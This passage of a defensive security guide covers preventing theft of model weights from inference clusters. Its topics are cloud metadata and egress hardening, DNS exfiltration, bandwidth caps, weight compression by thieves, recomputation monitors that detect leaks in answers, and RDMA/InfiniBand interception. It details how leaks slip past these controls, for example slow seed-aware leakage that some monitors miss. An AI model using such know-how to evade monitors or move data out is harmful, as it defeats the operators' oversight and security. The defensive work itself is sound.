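Operators who rent nodes often keep model weights in the provider's storage service, which normally has a public address. A private endpoint gives one storage account an address inside the operator's virtual network, so the nodes can load weights without a route to the internet.

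A network with no outbound route has no gateway to carry a node's packets outside. Nobody has to maintain a list of outside addresses, and someone with root on the node can't create a gateway. The operator must run the mirrors and internal services in the destination table, but having no route is still the best option for nodes that hold valuable weights. The metadata service and name server, which the cloud provider runs beside the machine, remain reachable and must be handled separately.

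### Closing the metadata service

AWS security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata service, Amazon's DNS server, its time service, or the task metadata addresses of ECS, Amazon's container service. Even if an operator deletes every outbound rule, any program on the node may still be able to get cloud credentials from the metadata service.

The safest setting is off. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, nothing on the machine can then read the metadata, and any software that relies on it will break. If the node does need the service, the operator should require session tokens:

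1. A program asks for a token with a PUT request, which ordinary web fetching doesn't use.
2. The service returns a token that lasts up to six hours and, as AWS explains, works only from the machine that requested it.
3. The program includes the token in a header each time it reads metadata.

An attacker who can only make fetch requests therefore usually fails at the first step. The service also rejects token requests that carry an X-Forwarded-For header, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. Proxies often add that header when they forward a request.

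An attacker in a container can send a PUT request to get a token, so requiring tokens isn't enough. The hop limit can help by restricting how many network hops the reply containing the token may travel. A container usually sits one hop behind its host, so a limit of 1 lets programs on the host get a token but not programs in the container. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* tells operators to choose 2 for machines that host containers, because a limit of 1 can break containers that need the service. A limit of 1 is better than 2 if the serving container needs no cloud credentials.

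Launch settings override the account's defaults, so a machine launched from a template that makes tokens optional will start that way even if the account requires them. An auditor should check running machines, and an administrator can add a permission rule that blocks the launch of any machine that doesn't require tokens.

### Two managed services compared

Some operators rent a finished inference service and never see the nodes. They still have to choose a network setting.

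Amazon SageMaker AI gives inference containers internet access by default. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* describes how to block it. When the operator sets `EnableNetworkIsolation` to true for a model, its container can't make any outbound calls, even to Amazon's own storage, and gets no AWS credentials. The platform fetches the weights and handles the logs separately. If the operator connects the model to a private virtual network, the platform's transfers go through that network, but the container still can't reach it. AWS requires network isolation for models from its marketplace.

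Azure Machine Learning controls outbound traffic through a setting for the whole workspace, which can contain many models. Setting it to `allow_only_approved_outbound` blocks all outbound traffic except to approved destinations, according to Microsoft's *Secure managed online endpoints by using network isolation*. A separate setting controls incoming requests, and commands to create, change or delete an endpoint still travel over the public network.

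Azure's list of approved destinations starts with Microsoft's sign-in, management and monitoring services, along with private endpoints for storage, passwords and container images, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation* (about 2024). An operator can add hostnames, but Azure then charges for a firewall, and Microsoft no longer guarantees protection against data theft through those destinations. Once a workspace is restricted to approved destinations, it can't go back to open internet access.

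SageMaker's setting better fits the destination table in the running example. The container gets no destinations or credentials, so there is little to misconfigure. Azure's setting suits a model that must call a database or search service while it answers.

### How an exit stays open by mistake

Kubernetes accepts a network policy even when the cluster has no plugin to enforce it. The policy appears in every listing, and the only symptom is that connections it should block still succeed.

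Nanos and colleagues found a commercial provider whose cluster didn't correctly enforce a default-deny policy, ran software more than two years old and exposed each node's Kubernetes control program on a public address. Together, these faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal other customers' credentials or run code in their workloads. The testers built one of these attacks and showed that it worked against a second account of their own. A company selling model access to the public was also a customer on the same machines. The provider later fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading.

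A working plugin can also fail to enforce a policy. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* describes a past bug in which a rule containing `protocol: ALL` caused the system to ignore the whole policy. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may also run unprotected for a while, and Kubernetes offers no way to tell when processing has finished.

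A pod can use its node's network address instead of getting its own, which is a common shortcut for giving serving software direct access to fast network cards. According to the Kubernetes documentation, most network plugins can't distinguish such a pod's traffic from the node's, so they don't apply pod policies to it. If a test connection to a blocked destination fails from an ordinary pod but succeeds from one with `hostNetwork: true`, the cluster has this gap. The metadata hop limit doesn't stop these pods either, because their traffic takes no extra hop. An operator can reject such pods when someone tries to create them, or enforce the block outside the node.

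**Hostname lookups.** DNS, the system that translates hostnames into addresses, can carry data out of a network that has no internet route. The node sends a query for a hostname to the cloud's name server, which forwards it to whoever runs that domain. AWS's *Route 53 VPC Resolver availability and scaling* confirms that such queries cross the public internet from AWS's own addresses. If an intruder puts stolen data in the hostname, the owner of the domain receives it.

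This channel is slow. AWS's *Constraints*, part of a guide to cloud DNS, gives a limit of 1,024 packets a second from each network interface to Amazon's name server. A hostname has at most 253 characters, so one interface could leak at most about 260 KB a second. At that rate, the 400 GB of weights in the running example would take almost 18 days, but a cloud password fits in one query. The leak doesn't appear in the firewall's log, because the node never contacts an outside address, but it does appear in the name server's log as many long, random-looking names under one domain.

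The simplest fix is a name server that resolves only internal hostnames for GPU nodes and never forwards their other queries. If the nodes need some outside names, a DNS filter can allow only those. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* describes a filter that can also look for patterns of data hidden in lookups. This filter answers any query that matches no rule, so an allowlist needs a final rule that blocks everything else. It also covers only queries that go through AWS's name server, so the ordinary firewall must block DNS traffic to other servers.

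If the operator allows a cloud storage service so that nodes can load weights, an attacker can open an account with the same service and copy data there. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* warns about this for Azure Storage. The firewall's log shows normal traffic to an approved destination, and the operator's storage logs don't record the transfer because the data went to someone else's account. An unexplained rise in the amount of data sent may be the only sign.

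Microsoft's remedy is a service endpoint policy, which limits storage traffic to accounts the operator names. The node should also have read-only access to those accounts, so that an attacker who compromises it can't easily store stolen files there.

Large services often share IP addresses, so an address-based rule can't allow one and block the others. According to Google Cloud, a rule that permits compute.googleapis.com also permits Google's other APIs, because they use the same address range. Azure's content delivery service, Front Door, has a similar problem, and Microsoft advises replacing one broad Front Door rule with two exact hostnames. If an unlisted site on a permitted address responds to a test request, the rule is too broad. A proxy that checks hostnames or a private endpoint can fix this.

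A proxy has to check the new destination after every redirect, which LMDeploy's address check failed to do. When a permitted site redirects a download to a content delivery network and the proxy blocks it, operators may be tempted to add the network's whole domain to the allowlist. Microsoft's list of hosts for Hugging Face models already has six entries, four of them for Docker. A blocked redirect usually appears in the proxy's log as a listed hostname followed immediately by an unlisted one.

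A DNS alias redirects a lookup from one hostname to another. AWS's DNS filter checks every name in a chain of aliases by default. An operator can configure it to check only the first name and trust the rest, but then the owner of the first domain controls where the lookup ends.

### Connections that must fail

Reading the configuration doesn't reveal most of these faults, so someone has to try the connections that should be blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that ran with internet access because of a misconfiguration, although the company and its partner both believed the tests had no such access.

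The tester should set up a small server outside the network and watch its log. An error message on the node doesn't prove that the packet was blocked, because "connection refused" can mean that the packet got out and the other end rejected it. The tester should also run each command from a machine with open access to confirm that the target works, and check that a normal user request still gets an answer.

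The operator should run the tests from the serving container, from a pod on the host's network if the cluster permits one, and as root on the node. The metadata tests should run only from the container, unless the operator has turned the metadata service off completely. All tests need to be repeated after every change to the plugin, the policies or the machine image.

| Connection to try | Fault if it succeeds |
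|---|---|
| The outside test server by numerical address, over IPv4 | The cluster isn't enforcing the policy, or the network has a route out |
| The same server over IPv6 | The rules cover only IPv4 |
| The same server over UDP, and with a ping | The rules cover only some protocols |
| The same server as soon as a new pod starts | The pod runs before its policy takes effect |
| A lookup of an outside hostname through the usual name server | The name server forwards questions to the internet |
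| A lookup sent straight to a public name server | Clients can bypass the DNS filter |
| On AWS, a lookup of an outside hostname through 169.254.169.253 or fd00:ec2::253 | Amazon's name server is still available |
| The metadata service at 169.254.169.254 and fd00:ec2::254, without a token | The service is on and doesn't require tokens |
| A token request to the same two addresses | The container can get a token and perhaps credentials |
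| A harmless file written to a storage account that the operator owns but hasn't listed | The rule permits the whole storage service |
| An unlisted site that shares an address with a listed one | The rule can't tell the two sites apart |
| An unlisted site through the proxy, directly and by redirect from a listed site | The proxy's list is too broad, or it doesn't check redirects |
| More data over a connection that was open before the operator removed its rule | The firewall still honours old connections |

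## Limiting how much data can leave

Even if all those connections fail, an intruder on a GPU node can still put stolen data into the answers that go to users, and a destination rule will let it through. The operator's one advantage is that the weights in the running example come to 400 GB, while a long answer is a few kilobytes. A cap on the outbound data rate can therefore leave plenty of room for answers and still lengthen the theft from eight seconds to days.

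### A cap on the example cluster

Suppose the cluster produces 100,000 tokens a second across all its users. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so the answers need about 0.4 MB/s. The operator caps all traffic leaving the four nodes at 1 MB/s, which allows for busy periods.

| What leaves | Through one uncapped 400 Gb/s port | Under a 1 MB/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| The weights at 8 bits per parameter (400 GB) | 8 seconds | 4.6 days |
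| The weights at 1 bit per parameter (50 GB) | 1 second | 14 hours |
| A long conversation's KV cache (8 GB) | 0.16 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A 10,000-token prompt as text (40 KB) | Almost no time | 0.04 seconds |

The 14-hour figure matters most for planning, because an attacker can compress the weights before sending them. An intruder who starts at six on Friday evening would finish by eight on Saturday morning. The cap only slows the theft, giving the operator's staff time to notice it and cut the connection, so it is of little use if nobody is on call at the weekend.

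An attacker who fills the whole cap also crowds out users' answers, and users will complain. One who takes only the spare 0.6 MB/s needs 7.7 days for the full weights or 23 hours for the one-bit copy. The operator should therefore set an alarm just above the normal volume of answers, well below the cap. A daily limit helps too. If answers average 0.2 MB/s, they total about 17 GB a day, and a limit of 25 GB would lengthen the theft of the full weights to 16 days.

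Real traffic is larger than the text it carries because serving software often sends each token in its own message, with labels and headers. If that brings a token to 200 bytes, the answers need 20 MB/s, and a cap high enough for them would allow the full weights to leave in under six hours. It is better for the nodes to send bare tokens in small batches to the gateway, which sits outside the cap and can add the labels and headers there.

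The cap has to cover every flow out of the nodes, including logs and hostname lookups. The internal object store and the staging machine also hold complete copies of the weights, so they need their own caps. The staging machine mostly downloads, so its cap can be very low.

A limit enforced on the node itself doesn't stop an attacker who has root access there. *SNAS* (2026), a design for controlling traffic from sandboxed programs, has this weakness because it uses a small program in the node's kernel to give each packet an earliest departure time. Enforcing the limit on a switch outside the node is safer, and using a slow link is safer still. An old 10 Mb/s Ethernet link carries at most 1.25 MB/s, whatever software runs at either end. It would also slow incoming prompts, so the operator might need a separate fast link that carries data only inwards.

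### From an online essay to a draft standard

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes an ambitious limit that keeps the total data leaving the inference servers over the model's whole life below the size of the weights. Even an attacker who controlled every server then couldn't get the model out over the network.

Greenblatt argues that this might be possible. If a lab expected its best model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on, the lab would do better to spend more on training. So the amount of text the model handles in use is probably within a factor of ten or a hundred of its training data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a well-known rule for using training compute efficiently, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens a model handles are prompts, which don't need to leave. The number of generated tokens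 may therefore be close to the number of parameters.

That conclusion is optimistic. A hundred times the training data would be 2,000 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt accepts that labs run smaller, cheaper models far more heavily than this reasoning allows. The running example generates about eight tokens per parameter each year and produces 400 GB of answers in less than 12 days. The example can't meet the ambitious target without heavily compressing its answers.

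Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break in physically, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. So far, the proposal has done better at the second, more modest goal.

Anthropic adopted a form of this limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures and calls them experimental. The controls limit the flow of data out of environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit, but said in its announcement that it expected to eventually reach rates low enough to make it very difficult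 to steal the weights before being detected.

Anthropic also reported that setting a limit had the benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems. Other operators who try this will probably find the same. Anthropic doesn't intend its protections as a whole to stop state attackers who target it specifically, or insiders who can request access to the weights. It describes the bandwidth controls as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case those become necessary.

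The SL5 draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, is meant for the attackers that Anthropic left out. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024, and means protection against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A non-profit task force wrote the draft, with contributions from security staff at AI labs, so that labs could reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. This first version, 0.1, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

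The draft places every machine with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. Hardware at its boundary must limit the outbound rate, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the attack. The draft leaves each organisation to choose the limit from the size of its model and how long a theft should take. Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that an organisation for which this isn't true needs other controls. They suggest reducing the outputs before they reach the boundary, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

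The draft's main case is a lab whose models do research internally, on a network with no external connections. A public inference service can use the same hardware cap but not the full isolation, because it has to send answers to customers over the internet.

### How far an attacker can compress the weights

Every estimate so far depends on how small a useful copy of the model can be. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a thief could compress the weights. The thief's file can be smaller than one made by ordinary compression, because the copy doesn't have to run fast and the thief can repair damage later with more training.

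They estimate the time for a theft with this formula:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

- *T* is the time in days.
- *M* is the original size of the model in bits.
- *c* is the compressed size divided by the original size.
- *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- *N* is the number of user accounts the attacker controls.
- *s* is the share of those bits that can carry stolen data.

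For a 32-fold compression, *c* should be 1/32, the value Brown and colleagues use. The paper's text describes *c* as the "multiplicative reduction in model size", which might lead a reader to put in 32, but that would give a longer theft time for a smaller file.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output. Their figures give these times:

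| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper also assumes that the operator has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. A thief using only text then succeeds 0.25% of the time with the full weights and 83% of the time with the compressed ones. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the second figure falls to 15%. Brown and colleagues keep the daily chance the same however much the attacker sends, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

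The measured compression is less dramatic than the 32-fold figure. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and then trained it on a billion tokens to repair it. They scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%:

| Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 54.9% |
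| 0.58 | 48.4% |

They describe the 1.15-bit version as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. It lost only 1.6 percentage points on the test, but its error in predicting ordinary web text rose more noticeably, from 3.28 to 3.69, so the test score alone understates the damage. The 32-fold compression in their time estimates would mean half a bit per parameter, which clearly damages the model.

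It is still unclear whether larger models compress better. Brown and colleagues think they do, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. But they tested only how closely the compressed parameters matched the originals, not whether the compressed model could still answer questions. The one larger model they tested on questions, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair to the method, but the result doesn't show that larger models are easier to compress.

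For the running example, one bit per parameter is a sensible planning figure, an eightfold reduction from the original 8-bit weights. If 0.1 bits per parameter turned out to work, the stolen file would be 5 GB and would pass through a 1 MB/s cap in about 83 minutes, which is too quick for most response teams. An operator with a very valuable model should leave a margin for that possibility.

Making the weights harder to compress doesn't help much. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model to resist compression, the cost to the attacker rose by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records the source and date of a copy. It survived further ordinary training, but they didn't test it against attempts to remove it. The watermark can help investigators after a theft, but it doesn't slow the theft itself.

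### Compressing the answers

The operator can use compression too. If legitimate answers take up less bandwidth, the cap can be lower. Greenblatt's scheme uses a weak model whose theft wouldn't matter much:

1. The operator puts one copy of the weak model inside the cap and another outside.
2. The strong model writes an answer inside the cap, and the weak copy there predicts each token in turn.
3. The inner side sends only enough data to correct the predictions. A token that the weak model expected costs almost nothing, and a surprising one costs more.
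4. The outer copy makes the same predictions, applies the corrections and recovers the exact text.

Fabien Roger tested this for Greenblatt with small open models and got below one bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for plain text. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits but thought that would need further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

In the running example, a year of answers comes to 394 GB at one bit per token, almost exactly the size of the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, it comes to 39 GB, which is smaller than even the one-bit copy of the model. Only the lower figure would meet Greenblatt's ambitious target for a year.

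Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues took this further in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (April 2026). They asked a model to rewrite its answer more briefly and then compressed the result, which reduced answers to between 3% and 4% of their original size. Choosing more compressible answers didn't lower quality on a coding test or a maths test. At 3%, the running example's answers need 12 KB/s. A cap with the same headroom as before would be 30 KB/s, and stealing the full weights would then take five months, or 19 days for the one-bit copy.

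The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, in which a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. Only the ten answers need to cross the boundary. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't. On the harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of them.

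Much of that improvement came from giving Haiku a second try. Haiku recovered 28% of the geometry problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 37% with Opus's help. On a programming test the figures were 36% and 38%. On AIME, a hard maths competition, Haiku did slightly better alone. The ten bits carry some of Opus's knowledge, but customers of a service that relied on them would get performance much closer to Haiku's than to Opus's.

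The less extreme methods are practical but have drawbacks. The gateway needs enough computing power to run the weak model. The two copies must also make identical predictions, which is difficult because GPUs can round numbers differently from one run to the next. Rewriting changes the words users receive, so it suits a chat service better than one that drafts contracts.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

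The rounding differences are also the main obstacle to checking whether a node is hiding data in its answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a number called the seed fixes the random choices. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to limit what a compromised server can leak:

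1. A trusted machine between the server and the users records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the records at random and runs the model on them. It already has the answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill, which is much cheaper than generating them.
3. It works out which token the seed should have produced at each position and how plausible the recorded token is, given normal rounding differences.
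4. Staff investigate answers that contain too many implausible tokens.

An attacker can still leak a little data by staying within the differences that the check accepts. Rinberg and colleagues used 500 real chat prompts to calculate an upper limit on that leak for four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was under 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. On the example cluster, an attacker who could otherwise use all 0.4 MB/s of the answers would be left with 2 KB/s. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take more than six years, and stealing the one-bit copy would take about 290 days.

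The paper gives conflicting false-alarm rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. If the operator of the example cluster checked every token, there would be 1,000 false flags a second at the higher rate and 10 at the lower.

A later test suggests that false alarms are a serious problem if an operator treats each flag as an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the 2025 rule to sequences of 250 answers and raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left each operator to decide how to combine flags from many tokens, so the test covered one simple way to use their method.

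The newer approach collects evidence across many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first measure how often, and by how much, honest answers differ from the recomputed ones. They need this baseline because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one different token, depending on the model. The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1. An answer with an unusually large difference raises the score, an answer without one can lower it, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. With honest traffic, the chance of reaching 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for unlucky initial measurements brings the maximum false-alarm risk to 1%.

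This monitor caught every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked slowly was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every attack at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

On the example cluster, 0.030 bits per token is about 380 bytes a second, so sending out the one-bit copy of the weights would take four years. By then the model would probably be worth little. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or a handful of long answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key.

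The guarantee on false alarms also depends on the prompts, the model and the serving software staying the same as when the operator took the initial measurements. Users constantly change what they ask about, and operators update their software, so they have to keep repeating the measurements.

In the running example, the gateway should choose the seeds and keep the records, because a root attacker on a GPU node could falsify both. Users shouldn't be able to choose seeds either. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the verification server will check. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target. But it only has to send out verdicts, so its cap can be tiny. This is a lot of work for a small operator, but it makes sense for a lab that has a very valuable model and already has a cap in place.

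### Many servers, pictures and other sites

**Many servers.** If each node has its own cap, an attacker can send data out faster by controlling more nodes. If each of the four example nodes may send 1 MB/s, an attacker who controls all four can get the full weights of a 400 GB model out in 28 hours, compared with 4.6 days from one node. Rinberg and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the model. At 1 MB/s per server, that takes 40 seconds.

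A cap on the combined traffic fixes this for the example, but it works less well for a very large service, whose legitimate output is also large. If 10,000 nodes each produce 0.1 MB/s of answers, the total is 1 GB/s, and a cap that allows this much traffic could also let an attacker steal 400 GB in less than seven minutes. The operator can divide the nodes into groups, each with its own cap and its own administrators, so that an attacker has to break into many groups to steal data that fast. Compressing and checking the answers also become much more valuable at this size.

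**Images and video.** Under the formula from Brown and colleagues, a cap quickly becomes less protective as outputs get larger. They estimate that an image is 1.5 MB, so sending one image a second would already exceed the example's cap. They suggest running the language model on separate machines from the models that produce pictures and speech. The language model sends a short text description within its cap, and an image model turns it into a picture. The image model's weights get less protection, which may be acceptable if they are less valuable. This doesn't work for a single model that produces both text and video, so a cap is a poor defence for such a service.

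**Copying between sites.** Operators sometimes have good reasons to move huge files. Under the example's cap, sending a new 400 GB model to a second site would take 4.6 days, and an operator in a hurry will be tempted to switch the cap off. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical disks for transfers above the limit. This rule is reasonable for an inference service, which might receive a new model every few weeks, but much harder to follow for training that runs across several sites and exchanges data constantly. They say such training may prove infeasible under the rule, and they list the problem among their open questions.

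Prefill and decode nodes must be on the same side of the boundary, because an 8 GB KV cache would take more than two hours to cross a 1 MB/s cap. Crash reports that contain a copy of a node's memory should also stay inside, because they are large and may include the weights.

**Prompts and credentials.** A cap does almost nothing to protect secrets as small as a password or a prompt. The spare 0.6 MB/s in the example is even enough to copy every answer the cluster produces in real time. To protect such data, an operator has to rely on destination rules, credentials that expire quickly, and limits on how many users' conversations an intruder on one node can reach.

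## What a compromised node can read on the cluster network

The number of conversations an intruder can reach from one GPU node depends mainly on what other machines send to that node. Cluster switches normally deliver a packet only to its destination, so root access on one node doesn't automatically reveal traffic between the others. An intruder can sometimes gain access to that traffic, for example by taking over a switch or the network's management software. RDMA doesn't encrypt data, so anyone who obtains the packets can read them.

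### What a node receives in normal operation

Every node in the running example already holds the full weights, so an attacker who compromises one would use the network mainly to reach user data, which is split across nodes. Each of the two prefill nodes handles about half of the long prompts, and each of the two decode nodes handles about half of the conversations.

An attacker can read more on a decode node than on a prefill node, because a decode node handles the prompt, the KV cache and the whole answer. A prefill node generates only the first token of the answer, but an attacker there can still read most of a long conversation, because each new prompt includes the earlier answers.

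The KV cache is by far the largest thing that the nodes exchange. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values. For each token, a head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers. At one byte per number, the cache for one token takes

2 × 100 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 204,800 bytes,

or about 205 kB, where the 2 counts keys and values. A 10,000-token prompt therefore produces a cache of about 2 GB, which takes about 41 ms to cross one 50 GB/s port. The 8 GB cache in the earlier examples belongs to a conversation of about 39,000 tokens. Some operators store each number in two bytes, which doubles the size and the transfer time.

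The text of that 10,000-token prompt is about 40 KB, some 50,000 times smaller than its cache. An intruder who steals a cache would therefore want to turn it back into text before trying to get it past an outbound cap. They could do this on the compromised node's GPUs with an attack like the one Luo and colleagues describe.

Some clusters also send activations, the intermediate values that one part of a model passes to the next, between nodes. In the running example they stay inside each node, on NVLink, but when a model is too big for one node, they have to cross the backend network. Inavolu and Hasan list this traffic between nodes among the main uses of RDMA, along with mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token to a few specialised parts that may sit on different nodes. An intruder on one node of such a cluster gets only a share of the weights but may receive activations from many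 more users' conversations.

### Why other nodes' traffic doesn't normally arrive

An Ethernet switch learns which hardware address is behind each of its ports and sends each packet to that port. On InfiniBand, the Subnet Manager gives every port an address, called a LID, and programs the switches with a route to it. NVIDIA's security guide describes InfiniBand as slightly stricter, because an Ethernet switch may send a packet to several ports when it doesn't recognise the address. An InfiniBand node also can't listen to a group's traffic until the Subnet Manager lets it join.

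Schmitt's 2019 thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks*, examined what a node can see on a real InfiniBand network. A standard tool, ibdump, captures the traffic of the node's own network card. Schmitt concluded that an attacker would have to tap a switch, split a cable or change the switches' forwarding tables to see other nodes' traffic.

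An intruder may also be able to intercept traffic on a flat Ethernet segment, where many machines share one switched network with no router between them. To find the hardware address for an IP address, a node asks the whole segment and accepts any answer, so an intruder with root can give a false one and receive packets meant for another node. This is an old attack on ordinary traffic. It is harder with RoCE because a network card usually stores its partner's hardware address when a connection starts, so the intruder has to give the false answer before then. They also have to pass the packets on at close to full speed, or the connection will fail and somebody will investigate. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed study of attacks on RDMA connections used here, assumes that the attacker can't eavesdrop, so its tests don't show whether interception works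 on RoCE in practice.

An attacker can read cluster traffic more simply through a mirrored port. Most switches can copy the traffic of one port to another for monitoring. If an administrator mirrors the backend network to a monitoring server, anyone who breaks into that server can read everything that crosses the mirrored ports. The operator should therefore protect the server as part of the cluster.

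An attacker who controls a DPU sees less traffic than one who controls a switch, because only the DPU's own node sends traffic through it. But the attacker may see that traffic before it is encrypted. In Inavolu and Hasan's system, for instance, the DPU copies the node's data into its own buffer and encrypts it on the way out.

The Subnet Manager is potentially the most useful target, because it programs every route. Schmitt found that root on any node can displace it with a diagnostic command. The command disables the switch port that connects the manager's machine to the network, and after at least ten seconds a standby manager, which an attacker could be running, takes over. Schmitt didn't build a malicious manager or redirect traffic, so the thesis demonstrates the takeover but not eavesdropping. The method also works less well if the manager runs on a switch, which has many ports to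 disable.

### Inside a RoCE packet

An attacker who has a copy of the packets can read them without decrypting anything. Inavolu and Hasan list the parts of a RoCE packet in order. In *Bedrock*, a design for defending RDMA networks, Xing, Hsu and colleagues confirm that all the headers and the payload travel in plaintext.

| Part | What it contains | What an eavesdropper gets from it |
|---|---|---|
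| Ethernet header | Hardware addresses | Which devices are communicating on this link |
| IP header | The two nodes' network addresses | Which nodes exchange caches, and when |
| UDP header | Destination port 4791 | Confirmation that this is RoCE traffic |
| Base transport header | The operation, the destination's connection number and a sequence number | Most of what a forger needs to imitate the next packet |
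| RDMA header | A memory address, a memory key and a length | The location of the data and the key that gives access to it |
| Payload | The data itself, up to 4,096 bytes | A piece of a KV cache |
| Two checksums | Numbers computed from the packet | Nothing, but a forger can recompute them |

Only some packets have an RDMA header. When a decode node pulls a cache, its read request carries the address and the key, and the prefill node's replies carry the data. When a prefill node pushes a cache, the first packet of each write carries the address, the key and some data, and the rest carry only data. A 2 GB cache fills about 500,000 packets, and the addresses can help an eavesdropper put the data back in order.

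In the running example, a tap on one cable captures about 256 MB of the 2 GB cache, because tensor parallelism gives each of the eight GPUs one of the eight key-value heads, and each GPU has its own port. That may still be enough for the attack from Luo and colleagues, since a single head has entries from all 100 layers.

The checksums catch accidental damage but don't prove who sent a packet, because the method for computing them is public. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who proposed an encrypted version of RDMA called sRDMA in 2020, warn that an attacker on the network path can alter packets as well as read them. If the packets contain program code, the attacker can insert their own code.

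Connection details can leak before any RDMA transfer, when two machines exchange addresses and keys. Standard RDMA libraries don't encrypt that exchange, according to Xing and colleagues, although an application can set up the connection over a secure protocol.

### What InfiniBand's keys authorise

InfiniBand and RoCE packets have the same transport header, RDMA header and payload, but the addressing in front of them differs. InfiniBand also uses several values that its documentation calls "keys", which can mislead readers who associate the word with encryption.

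| Key | What it authorises | Which device checks it |
|---|---|---|
| M_Key (management) | Changes to a port's network settings | The card or switch that receives the change |
| P_Key (partition) | Communication between members of a group | The receiving card, and the switch next to it if the operator turns this on |
| Q_Key (queue) | Delivery to a program that accepts messages from many senders | The receiving card |
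| L_Key (local) | A program's use of registered memory on its own machine | That machine's card |
| R_Key (remote) | A partner's access to registered memory over the network | The card of the machine that holds the memory |

None of these keys encrypts the payload. NVIDIA describes them as access tokens that play no part in cryptography. The card compares the key in the packet with the one it expects and drops the packet if they differ. The keys also travel in plaintext, except for the L_Key, which a program uses on its own machine.

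The P_Key isn't a secret. It has 16 bits, one of which marks the membership type, so there are only 32,768 possible partitions. It separates nodes because an application can't write an arbitrary P_Key into its packets. The application has to choose one from a table on the card, which the Subnet Manager fills in.

Within a partition, full members can communicate with any member, while limited members can communicate only with full members. The four example nodes would need to be full members of the same partition to exchange caches, so the P_Key would not stop them from communicating with each other.

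### Whether root can get past the keys

NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* claims that cards and switches enforce all of these keys in hardware, so "even root access on a compromised server can't override them". It also claims that each card's hard-coded identifier, the GUID, makes spoofing "nearly impossible".

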